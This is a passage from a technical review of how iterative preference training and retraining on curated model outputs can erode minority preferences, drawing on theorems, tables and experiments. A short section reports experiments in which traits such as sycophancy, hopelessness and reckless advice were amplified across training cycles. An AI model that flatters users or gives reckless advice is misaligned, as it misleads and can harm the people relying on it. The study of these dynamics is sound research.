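More seriously, a response that has become rare is hard to recover. Suppose that after several rounds most annotators come to prefer blunt answers. Blunt answers still appear in only 4% of the sets they see, so the model gets little evidence of the change. Shu and colleagues show that training longer on a stored sample can't make up for responses missing from it, and that finding a response with probability $p$ takes on the order of 1/$p$ samples. Drawing new samples from the updated model helps if the rare response scores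 well, because each round makes high-scoring responses more common in the next sample and low-scoring ones rarer.

Thinning can also take away what a minority gained from a compromise, as when red lost its lead over blue in the earlier election once green became rare. Keeping all the old comparisons only delays this loss. Suppose the first round has equal numbers of red–blue, red–green and blue–green comparisons, and the model then stops producing green, so that every new comparison is between red and blue. Red stays ahead only while there are fewer than two red–blue comparisons for every red–green one. A second round a third the size of the first brings red and blue level, and a larger one puts blue ahead.

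The remaining candidates may also become more alike. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024, *AIPO*) found that responses sampled from the model in training were much more similar to each other than responses from a mixture of other models, which made them harder to rank. When the researchers repeated the process over several rounds with an automatic judge, the model's drift towards long answers got worse. Developers can get more varied candidates by sampling from different models or by using the negatively correlated sampling described earlier.

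### How the policy changes the reward model

Collecting new judgments in every round sometimes reinforces the reward model's mistakes instead of correcting them, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) explain in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The reward model overrates some responses, and optimisation makes those responses more common, so they dominate the sample the developer uses to retrain the reward model. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, retraining on this narrow sample can leave it with errors that push the policy further in the same direction.

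Their mathematics treats this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A change in the policy affects its reward in two ways. It changes how often the policy produces responses that score well now, and it changes the data for the next reward model, and so the scores themselves. The full effect of producing a response is therefore

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how including the response in the training data would change the scores of the policy's outputs in general. Standard training in rounds optimises only $r$. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse, and propose adding an estimate of $s$ to the objective. In its simplest form, the estimate is the change in the response's score at the latest retraining. If new judgments have just lowered a score, the policy gets less credit for producing that response.

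The correction was tested on a Llama model with one billion parameters over 500 short cycles, with a second language model in place of the annotators. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the practical version of the correction beat standard training in 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. A version with direct access to that second model's preferences won 63%. In simulations with small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity.

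The theory assumes everyone wants the same thing, so it doesn't predict what happens to a minority. The correction makes the policy's target more accurate, but an accurate target still favours the majority's answer. The feedback loop could also distort the scores of rare responses. A reward model with limited capacity fits the responses it is trained on, and after several rounds few of those are blunt. Its scores for blunt answers could then drift in either direction, with few new comparisons to correct them.

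### Two published pipelines

Meta has published unusually detailed accounts of training in rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for a general-purpose model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally and deployed the other eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

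| | Llama 3 | CharacterFlywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The pre-trained model | The Llama 3.1 70B model, apparently for every version |
| Reference model | Not stated; normally the model at the start of DPO | A moving average of the initial and intermediate models |
| Responses for judgment | One each from two recent models | Samples from a pool of models, or rewritten responses |
| Judges | Annotators, with new judgments each round | Trained annotators, with new judgments each round |
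| Old comparisons | All kept for the reward model; mainly the latest used for DPO | All kept for the reward model |

Neither pipeline simply continues training the last round's model, which seems to put both in the first row of the starting-weights table. But the rounds still aren't independent, because the previous model's outputs return as training data. In each Llama 3 round, the team took between 10 and 30 responses to a prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these winning responses before starting DPO. The CharacterFlywheel team also rebuilt a dataset of winning responses for every version. If the reward model always scores encouraging answers above blunt ones, a blunt answer enters such a dataset only when all the sampled responses to a prompt are blunt. ("Mathematical models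 of endless retraining on selected outputs" analyses this kind of selection.)

Some other choices probably help minorities. Using responses from two differently trained models makes annotators more likely to see a real contrast. Keeping old comparisons preserves votes from when the model's responses were more varied. The Llama 3 team also asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response, and discarded comparisons in which the chosen one was only slightly or marginally better. If the majority mildly prefers encouragement and the minority strongly prefers bluntness, this filter removes a larger share of the majority's votes. If the minority's preference is the mild one, it removes a larger share of the minority's.

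CharacterFlywheel shows how much the comparisons changed between batches. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the newest batch of that data, but only 56 to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining it on each new batch raised its accuracy on that batch to between 72 and 74%. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines largely the same, so changes in the conversations and responses may explain much of the drop in accuracy, but the figures can't rule out changes in the annotators' preferences.

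The share of responses with a positive tone also rose over the 15 versions, from about 45% to 60%. Emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team changed the annotation guidelines and the training data. A trend that builds up over several rounds can therefore be reversed, at least if someone notices it. The team tracked emojis, lists, refusals and preachiness, but not the share of responses that suited any minority of users.

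Their way of measuring progress would make such a loss hard to see. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses. Nie and colleagues found single judgments too noisy to show whether a reward model had improved, so they recommended testing on pairs where all three agreed. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it excludes every pair on which one annotator dissented. A reward model could get steadily worse at predicting a minority's choices without its test score changing.

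### How much training still depends on people's votes

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reward in current use: human feedback, program checks of answers (mostly in mathematics and coding), and rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each response. Developers don't disclose how much of each they use.

Votes still matter for some products. In CharacterFlywheel, the reward came mainly from the preferences of trained annotators and less from predictions of users' behaviour. Nie and colleagues explain that the quality of a social conversation is subjective and can't be checked objectively, as a sum can. Human comparisons also remain effective for training general assistants. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a Llama model against a reward model built from such comparisons raised its score on Arena Hard from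 62% to 87%. In that test, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival.

The growing use of checkable rewards therefore reduces the worry about erosion less than it might seem to. It replaces votes mainly on questions with right answers, where a minority view is usually a mistake, like the belief that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. There is no such check for whether to be blunt about a business plan, so developers still need someone's judgment.

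That judgment may come from another model. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), people labelled only 15% of the data. A reward model trained on those labels scored new responses, and the researchers used its scores to select data for the next iteration. This can further weaken a minority preference. When 60% of annotators prefer encouragement, a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response picks the encouraging one every time. A 60 to 40 split becomes 100 to 0 in the new labels, and the 40% are not asked again. A judge that chose the encouraging answer only 60% of the time would avoid this, but it would add noise to questions that have a right answer.

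The effects of a rubric can compound in the same way, even without voters. Suppose a rubric scores encouraging answers 0.1 points higher than blunt ones, β is 0.1, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Each fully optimised round then multiplies the odds against a blunt answer by 2.7. After five rounds, a model that began with an even mixture gives blunt answers 0.7% of the time. This shift comes from a small bonus in the criteria, which somebody may have written without thinking about bluntness.

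A written criterion can also protect a rare preference in a way that votes can't. If the rubric rewards a blunt assessment whenever the user asks for one, blunt answers score highest on those prompts, even if 95% of annotators would have chosen something kinder. The outcome then depends on whether the people who write the rubric know that the minority exists. When the next round's prompts come from user conversations, they come only from people who kept using the product ("Whether fairness in every round protects minorities in the long run" discusses users who leave).

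## Mathematical models of endless retraining on selected outputs

Llama 3's developers trained each new model partly on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. Theorists call this kind of step curation and have studied what happens if a developer repeats it forever. Curation means choosing one response from each pool of $K$ samples and training the next model on the chosen responses. The theorems differ on whether a minority preference survives, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who chooses.

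### The curation update

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe a round in three steps:

1. Sample $K$ responses independently from the current model, $p_t$.
2. Choose one of them at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the score of response $x$. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
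3. Train the next model to reproduce the distribution of the winners.

If training is perfect and there are unlimited winners to train on, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H(x),\qquad H(x)=K\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(x_2)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the other $K-1$ responses in the pool. $H(x)$ is $K$ times the chance that $x$ wins. A response that wins more often than one time in $K$ becomes more common, and one that wins less often becomes rarer.

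Suppose a model gives encouraging and blunt answers equally often, and encouraging ones win 60% of head-to-head comparisons. If each pool has two responses, half of the pools contain two answers of the same kind, so selection has no effect in them. The blunt share falls only to 45% after one round and to 26% after five. With a very large pool, it falls to 40% after one round and to 12% after five.

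In the large-pool case, $H(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of curation then produce the same model as one round of RLHF with β set to $1/t$. Curation therefore compounds like training with a moving reference model, although it has no explicit penalty or reference model.

### One reward for everyone

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the same reward governs every selection, the model collapses onto the responses with the highest score. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in each round by at least

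$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r(x)}}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score. The process therefore can't stop while the model still gives responses with different scores. If several responses tie for the top score, they all survive, in the same proportions as in the original model. The theorem requires perfect training, scores with an upper limit, and an original model that gives the top-scoring responses some positive probability.

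Under this theorem, a minority's favourite response disappears in the limit even if its score is only slightly below the winner's, but the decline can be slow. With large pools and a deficit of 0.01 points, the response's odds against the winner take about 460 rounds to fall to a hundredth of their original value. With a deficit of 2.94 points, which corresponds to a 95 to 5 split, they take two rounds.

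The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, regardless of class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selection can therefore erode a category even when no one has expressed a preference against it. For example, a reward model that gave higher scores to familiar phrasing might make blunt answers rarer just because their phrasing was less conventional.

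### Mixing in original data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied an anchor. In every round, a share α of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, such as human-written text or the original model's outputs, and the rest comes from curation:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)H(x)$$

The second term can't be negative, so the model always gives any given response at least α times as often as the reference source does. If 20% of the reference answers are blunt and α is 10%, at least 2% of the model's answers will be blunt after any number of rounds. This minimum holds for any pool size and any reward, as long as training reproduces the mixture accurately.

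The long-run share is somewhat above the floor, because a minority's responses sometimes win. Suppose blunt answers win 20% of comparisons, make up 20% of the reference data, and the pool size is two. Solving the update for a share that no longer changes gives:

| Share of reference data, α | Floor for blunt answers | Long-run share of blunt answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
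| 10% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% |

Using a fixed reference model in the KL penalty offers much weaker protection than mixing its text into the training data. In the earlier example with an even reference model, an 80 to 20 split and a β of 0.1, the penalty left the minority with 0.0001% of the output. Replacing 10% of the training data with text from the same reference model would guarantee 5%, because mixing adds a fixed amount, whereas the penalty multiplies the reference probability by a factor that can be tiny.

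When two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 training images in each round were real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in the confidence test. The average reward still rose before levelling off, so anchoring doesn't necessarily prevent improvement. But the floor it provides depends on the reference data. If the original data contains almost no blunt answers, even a large α guarantees only a tiny share of them.

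### Annotators whose tastes vary at random

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the model to annotators who disagree. They add a random amount, ε, to each candidate's score. It represents both differences in taste between people and inconsistency within one person. They then analyse four cases:

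| | No reference data | A share α of reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool | The model collapses onto the best-scoring responses. A small change in scores can change the outcome completely. | There is one possible outcome, whatever the starting point, if α exceeds $(K-1)/K$. Small changes in scores have small effects. |
| Infinite pool | The same collapse and the same instability | The model converges to an outcome with an explicit formula. Small changes have small effects under an additional assumption. |

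Without reference data, the outcome is unstable. If two responses have tied scores, both survive forever, but adding 0.01 to one score eventually eliminates the other. The condition for a finite pool is strict, since α must exceed one half when annotators compare two responses and three-quarters when they compare four. It is a sufficient condition, so smaller shares might also work. The floor from mixing doesn't depend on this condition.

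Zhao and colleagues draw ε independently for each candidate in the pool, so annotators in the model have no consistent tastes, even within a single choice. Someone who likes bluntness should favour every blunt answer they see, but in this model the same person could love the first and hate the second. The theorem therefore does not show that minorities disappear when annotators really disagree.

With a large pool, all the annotators therefore merge into a single average utility,

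$$Q(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\right]$$

and the update is the one for a single reward, with $Q(x)$ in place of $e^{r(x)}$. If ε has the same distribution for every response, it cancels out, and the annotators' disagreements have no effect on the outcome.

If the distribution of ε can differ between responses, averaging can let a minority's preference take over. Suppose 80% of annotators score encouraging answers 1 and blunt ones 0, while the other 20% score encouraging answers 0 and blunt ones 3. The average utility is 2.4 for encouraging answers and 4.8 for blunt ones, so blunt answers gradually take over the entire output. If each annotator instead applied one taste to the whole pool, both kinds would survive, with blunt answers at about 27% under the group model described below. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues therefore applies to noisy judgments of a shared reward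 and doesn't show what happens to a group with a stable preference.

### An owner and a public that choose in turn

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider two parties with different rewards. In each round, the model's owner selects responses from a pool and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them, and these selections join a growing dataset. The long-run outcome depends on how far the two parties' favourites overlap:

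- If they have the same favourites, the output collapses onto those.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If their favourites don't overlap, only the owner's survive, and among these only the ones that the public likes best.

Falahati and colleagues attribute the owner's power in the third case to moving first, but their assumptions suggest a different explanation. They treat the next model as an exact copy of the owner's selection from the current model. The public's choices enter the dataset, but the equation for the next model contains only the owner's reward. Read literally, that equation would give the public no influence, not even a choice among the owner's favourites.

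We can check the explanation by letting both selections shape the next model. With large pools, the owner's selection multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r_O(x)}$, apart from a constant, and the public's multiplies it by $e^{r_P(x)}$. The result is the same in either order:

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r_O(x)+r_P(x)}$$

The response with the highest total score then wins. Suppose the owner scores gushing, balanced and blunt answers at 2, 1.5 and 0, and the public scores them at 0, 1.5 and 2. Balanced answers have the highest total and take over, although they are nobody's favourite. According to the theorem in *The Alignment Game*, gushing answers would take over instead. The owner has priority because it controls the training data, and going first matters only because the model trains on the first selection.

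The experiments are inconclusive. In one test, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote short texts for an owner and a public that wanted different lengths. When their preferred ranges didn't overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the public's range as five to six words, but it gives the owner's as one to three in one place and three to four in another. The result supports the theorem if the owner's range was three to four words. If it was one to three, four words suits neither party and looks like a compromise.

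The owner's priority doesn't apply directly to a majority and a minority of annotators, because both groups judge the same responses at the same stage and the developer trains on choices from both. The theorem also doesn't depend on the size of the two parties, so a few employees could prevail over millions of users. It better fits a case where annotators decide what the model learns and users can only choose among the answers that remain. Users who like blunt answers might then lose even if they are common.

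Falahati and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different sets of favourites, the process can't have all three of these properties:

- **Coverage:** responses that only one party likes best keep a positive share, for both parties.
- **Symmetry:** swapping the two parties' rewards doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence from the start:** the outcome is the same for any original model that gives every response some probability.

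The paper extends this conclusion to every repeated process based on Bradley–Terry choices. That is too broad, because a process in which the parties share the selections can have all three properties.

### Groups that share the selections

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied such a process in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. For each selection, one group is drawn at random, the minority with probability $q$ and the majority with probability $1-q$, and that group's reward determines the choice from the whole pool. This describes stable preferences better, because a person who likes bluntness applies the same taste to every candidate.

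Under certain conditions, both groups' favourites survive forever without any original data. Each round still favours high-scoring responses, but each group has its own, and the minority replenishes its favourites whenever it has a turn. Falahati (2026) concludes that the long-run outcome depends on whether preferences act jointly or in sequence, in a master's thesis covering both processes, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*.

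The main condition concerns leakage, the extent to which one group's judgments also reward the other group's favourite responses. If a group scores its own favourite Δ points above the other group's, its leakage is

$$\kappa=e^{-\Delta}$$

when scores are flat, meaning that a group gives the same score to every response of one kind. As leakage approaches zero, the minority's output share approaches $q$. Falahati and colleagues show that this outcome is a weighted Nash bargaining solution. Among all mixtures of the two groups' favourites, it maximises the product of the groups' gains, after raising the minority's gain to the power $q$ and the majority's to the power $1-q$.

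### How much leakage a minority can survive

For leakage above zero, the paper gives only a range for the minority's long-run share. With flat scores, equal leakage in both directions and a very large pool, we can work out the exact value. The following result is derived here and doesn't appear in the paper. Let $a$ be the minority's output share. On the minority's turns, its favourite has weight 1 and the majority's has weight κ, and on the majority's turns the weights are reversed. The share after a round is therefore

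$$f(a)=q\,\frac{a}{a+\kappa(1-a)}+(1-q)\,\frac{\kappa a}{\kappa a+1-a}$$

Setting $f(a)=a$ and solving gives two uninteresting answers, 0 and 1, and a third:

$$a_\infty=\frac{q-(1-q)\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

If this value is positive, a minority's share moves towards it from any starting point where both kinds of response exist. Otherwise, the share goes to zero.

| Minority's share of selections, $q$ | κ = 0 | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 |
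|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

With a leakage of 0.2, a group with 30% of the selections keeps 20% of the output, a group with 20% keeps 5%, and a group with 10% disappears. The published range for the group with 30% of the selections is 12.5% to 37.5%.

Someone with leakage κ picks the other group's favourite in a head-to-head choice with probability $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. Put more simply, the minority survives only if this probability is below $q$. A 5% minority therefore needs people in both groups to choose the other side's answer less than 5% of the time. Careless choices count as leakage too, so inconsistent annotators could eliminate a rare preference in this model even if they make mistakes equally often in both directions.

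The process also shows that the impossibility theorem doesn't always apply. Suppose there are only two responses, each group makes half the selections, and both groups have the same leakage, below 1. Each response then ends up with exactly half of the output, whatever the starting shares, as long as neither is zero. Both responses survive, and swapping the groups changes nothing. The theorem can still apply when the owner and the public choose in turn.

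### Why a small pool can eliminate a minority

Even with no leakage, a group can choose its favourite only if the pool contains it. When it's the minority's turn, its response wins unless all $K$ candidates are of the other kind. When it's the majority's turn, the minority's response wins only if every candidate is of that kind. So the share after a round is

$$f(a)=q\left[1-(1-a)^K\right]+(1-q)\,a^K$$

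When $a$ is small, this is approximately $qKa$. The minority's share therefore grows from near zero only if $qK$ exceeds 1. This condition is also derived here.

With two candidates, every group below half of the annotators eventually loses its whole share. A 20% minority whose favourite starts at half of the outputs goes through these shares:

| Pool size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | In the long run |
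|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 21% | 11% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Very large | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With pairs, the share of blunt answers falls less in the first round, but it keeps falling in later rounds. When blunt answers make up 5% of the output, only about 10% of pairs contain one. The minority makes 20% of the selections, so it can choose a blunt answer in about 2% of all selections, and the majority almost never chooses one.

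When there is only one reward, a larger pool of candidates speeds up the collapse, and Ferbach and colleagues describe small pools as a form of regularisation, or restraint on training. If groups take turns, a larger pool instead protects the minority by giving it more chances to find something it likes. A 5% minority needs more than 20 candidates to be protected. Choosing the best of nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, would protect only groups above 11%.

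When annotators compare pairs and there are only two kinds of response, stable groups don't change the result. The update depends only on how often blunt answers beat encouraging ones, so two groups with firm opinions produce the same model as identical annotators who choose blunt answers at the same overall rate. The group model protects rare preferences only when there are more than two candidates and one person's taste determines each choice. Llama 3's pools of 10 to 30 responses met the first condition but not the second, because one reward model chose every winner.

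### Compromises that replace the minority's favourite

Falahati and colleagues assume that responses outside the two groups' favourites become rarer by at least a fixed proportion in every round. This rules out a compromise that both groups support, which the researchers acknowledge would have to count as a third favourite. Such compromises are common in practice. For example, a balanced assessment of a business plan might be acceptable both to people who prefer bluntness and to those who prefer encouragement.

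To see what a compromise can do, suppose pools are very large and each group gives no weight to the other's favourite. On every turn, a balanced answer gets $m$ times the weight of the choosing group's favourite. If the output has settled at $q$ blunt and $1-q$ encouraging, each round multiplies the share of a rare balanced answer by

$$q\,\frac{m}{q}+(1-q)\,\frac{m}{1-q}=2m$$

The balanced answer therefore spreads if $m$ exceeds a half, meaning each group would choose it over its own favourite more than a third of the time. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the minority.

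With $m$ at 0.6 and a 5% minority, the long-run output is 87.5% encouraging, 12.5% balanced and 0% blunt. Annotators who prefer blunt answers can now pick balanced ones on their turns, and eventually they have no blunt ones to pick. This counts as erosion, but they may prefer it to a model that gives only encouraging answers, and the 12.5% share of balanced answers is larger than their 5% share of the annotators.

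### What the experiments found

The simplest experiment supports the theory. Falahati and colleagues simulated two-dimensional points with two targets far apart and selected from pools of 100. The share of points near each target closely followed $q$, including when $q$ was 10%. There was almost no leakage in this test, and the pool was ten times larger than a 10% minority needs. The researchers also fitted a model with exactly two clusters from the tenth round on, which made both groups easy to represent.

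As the targets moved closer together, the output merged into a compromise between them at a distance of about 2, compared with more than 8 in the main test.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to minorities. Two rewards each favoured a different class of image, and the researchers varied how often each applied. They measured class entropy, which is zero if all images belong to one class, 0.69 if split evenly between two, and 2.30 if split evenly between ten.

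| Share of selections for the less frequent reward, $q$ | Measured entropy | Entropy if two classes had shares $q$ and $1-q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 |

For $q$ from 10% to 30%, the minority's class had nearly vanished. The highest of these three entropies was 0.11, which means that at most about 2.4% of images were outside the largest class. A loop that preserved minorities in proportion to their size would have produced much higher entropies. At 50%, the entropy was too high for two classes alone, so some images from other classes had also survived.

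These results suggest a survival threshold between 30% and 40%. Either a pool size of three or a leakage of about 0.5 would produce such a threshold, but the paper doesn't report the pool size or the scale of the rewards for this test. Imperfect training could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, sharing out the selections did not protect minorities of up to 30% in this experiment.

A minority's survival can depend on whether the other groups share a favourite. A 20% group did much better when it faced four other groups of the same size. With five equally frequent rewards, entropy reached 1.69, slightly above the 1.61 for an even split among five classes. The group model predicts this kind of advantage. At a leakage of 0.3, a 20% group that has become rare shrinks by about 9% per round if the other 80% share one favourite, but grows by about 17% per round if they divide evenly among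 four.

Another test used three automatic image-quality scorers as the rewards. When selection used only two of them, variation in the third's scores collapsed almost as much as it did under a single reward. Selection by several groups doesn't generally protect a group that is left out.

The paper also tests how pool size affects the process, using pools of 16, 32, 256, 512 and 1,024. With larger pools, the average reward rose faster and diversity fell faster, and sizes above 256 made little further difference. This supports using the large-pool formula for pools of hundreds, but the researchers didn't measure a minority's share or test pools of two or four, which are more typical of human comparisons. Without leakage, even their smallest pool is large enough to protect any group above about 6%.

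Two tests used language models, and both gave the two rewards equal weight. In the first, the rewards favoured different text lengths, and a small GPT-2 model kept a wider range of lengths when the two target lengths were further apart. The pool of texts retained its original human-written sequences, so the process wasn't purely synthetic.

The second test is closer to how chatbots are trained. The researchers put Qwen-2.5-1.5B through 30 rounds of retraining with 500 responses each, using one automatic judge of helpfulness and another of safety. Selecting for helpfulness alone made the model less safe, and selecting for safety alone made it less helpful. Alternating between the two judges at random kept both helpfulness and safety reasonably high. It also left about 60% of the two-word sequences in the model's output distinct, compared with 47 to 49% with a single judge.

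That is useful evidence that collapse is not inevitable, but it has little bearing on rare preferences because neither judge was in the minority. A response can also be both helpful and safe, so the model could satisfy both judges without keeping two kinds of answer.

### Users whose tastes change

All these models assume that people's preferences stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. They describe a response by a list of features, φ, and users' taste by a list of weights, $w$, so that responses whose features match the weights score highly. After each round of curation, the taste moves a fraction δ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

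$$w_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,w_t+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t+1}}\left[\varphi(x)\right]$$

Without reference data, any response with distinct features can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage. The model produces it more often, users come to like it more, and they then select it more often. This may be a response that users would not have chosen if their tastes had stayed the same.

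With enough reference data, retraining has only one possible long-run outcome, whatever the model and the users' tastes were like at the start. Wei and colleagues give an explicit condition for this, but at the settings of their main experiments it would allow only about one curated example in ten billion. They note that the calculation assumes the worst case, and their experiments used far more curated data than the theorem permits.

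On CIFAR-10 with no reference data, users who initially liked aeroplanes ended up with more than 95% aeroplanes after 20 rounds, and those who initially liked cats ended up with mostly cats. When 90% of the training data in each round was real images, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. But δ was only 0.01, so tastes could move at most about 18% of the way towards any fixed target in 20 rounds. Users with fixed tastes would probably have produced similar results, so the experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes.

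Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data that keeps rare classes above a minimum share at the lowest cost. They wanted four classes, such as frogs and ships, to make up at least 8% of the output each:

| Reference data | Share of reference data, α | Protected classes after 20 rounds | Cost in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 5.9–7.7% | 41,000 |
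| All ten classes equally | 80% | 9.7–11.3% | 65,600 |
| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4–11.3% | 44,043 |

For separate classes like these, the condition is the same as the floor from mixing, so α times a class's share of the reference data must be at least 8%. With α at 33%, each of the four classes must make up about 24% of the reference data, which leaves almost none for the other six. Raising the floor for one group therefore leaves less room for the others. Guaranteeing ten minorities 5% of the output each would take up half of the training data and require the developer to know about all ten in advance.

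The model has a single taste for all users, so it can't directly show what happens to a minority, but we can add changing tastes to the group model. Suppose the minority's share of the annotators, $q$, slowly drifts towards its output share. With no leakage and large pools, the two are equal and nothing changes. With any leakage, a minority's long-run output share is below $q$, so the group starts to shrink, which reduces its output share further. At a leakage of 0.2, the output share of a 30% minority would first settle near 20%. As people got used to the other kind of answer, the group would shrink below the survival threshold of 17% of annotators, and its favourite answers would then disappear.

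Adding data from a fixed source in every round would limit both declines. If 10% of the training data in every round came from a source in which 30% of answers were blunt, neither the share of blunt answers nor the share of people who prefer them could fall below 3%.

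## What experiments on language models show about repeated training

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) treats compounding as an established fact. It argues that biased outputs influence people's decisions, which then enter the training data, so that "each new model embodies these distortions more deeply than the last". The evidence it cites concerns single steps of this loop. Models exaggerate biases in their training data, and participants in hiring experiments adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased model they worked with.

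In several experiments, researchers have repeated the training and measured the model after each round, which is necessary to show that the loop compounds. It is much harder to find experiments that show it compounding against a minority, because researchers must also know what a real minority wants and count the responses that suit it.

### Training on a model's own text

In the simplest loop, which has no annotators, each model learns to imitate text written by the previous one. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran such a loop on logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The models produced correct outputs, but the outputs became less varied. Fresh data slowed this decline but didn't stop it. The theorem on mixing in original data predicts that the decline should end at a floor, but it assumes perfect training,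 and the decline in this experiment may not have reached its floor yet.

To test whether a trait grows over repeated training, Roe and colleagues trained an initial model on a few examples of the trait, sampled its outputs, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. They tested seven traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, reckless advice, and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. After each cycle, another language model scored the answers to 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. By the study's criterion, amplification means a rise of at least 15 points.

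Two of the three training methods were pure imitation. In one, chat models copied the previous model's answers to requests for advice. In the other, models copied free-form documents the previous model had written. Each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text carried over. Traits mostly held steady or faded, and in some runs they lasted 20 cycles without growing. Only 12 of the 270 document-training trials showed amplification.

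The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in one chat model that had started with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. When the researchers reran cases of amplification in chat models with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only one of 170. The last figure probably makes amplification look rarer than it is. For hopelessness and sycophancy, two extra examples could determine whether the first model acquired the trait at all, so many of the retrained models started with almost none of it to amplify.

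These results suggest that copying alone doesn't push a model steadily in one direction. If a preference round only copied, blunt answers that made up 5% of the output would stay near 5%, apart from sampling error.

### Bias against unusual members of a profession

Existing social biases may behave differently from added traits. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions and then five more times, each time on biographies written by the latest model. After each iteration, the model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two options. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the model was right about men and about women. The overall gap below combines these differences across professions and is given in percentage points.

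| Training text | Each iteration starts from | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Latest model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Model continues the opening of a human biography | Latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Model continues the opening of a human biography | Same early model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
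| Model writes a new biography after seeing three examples | Latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Model writes a new biography after seeing three examples | Same early model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The comparison with human text shows that repeated training alone didn't widen the gap. Training on model-written text widened it, even though human writing still made up about half of each biography in the second and third rows.

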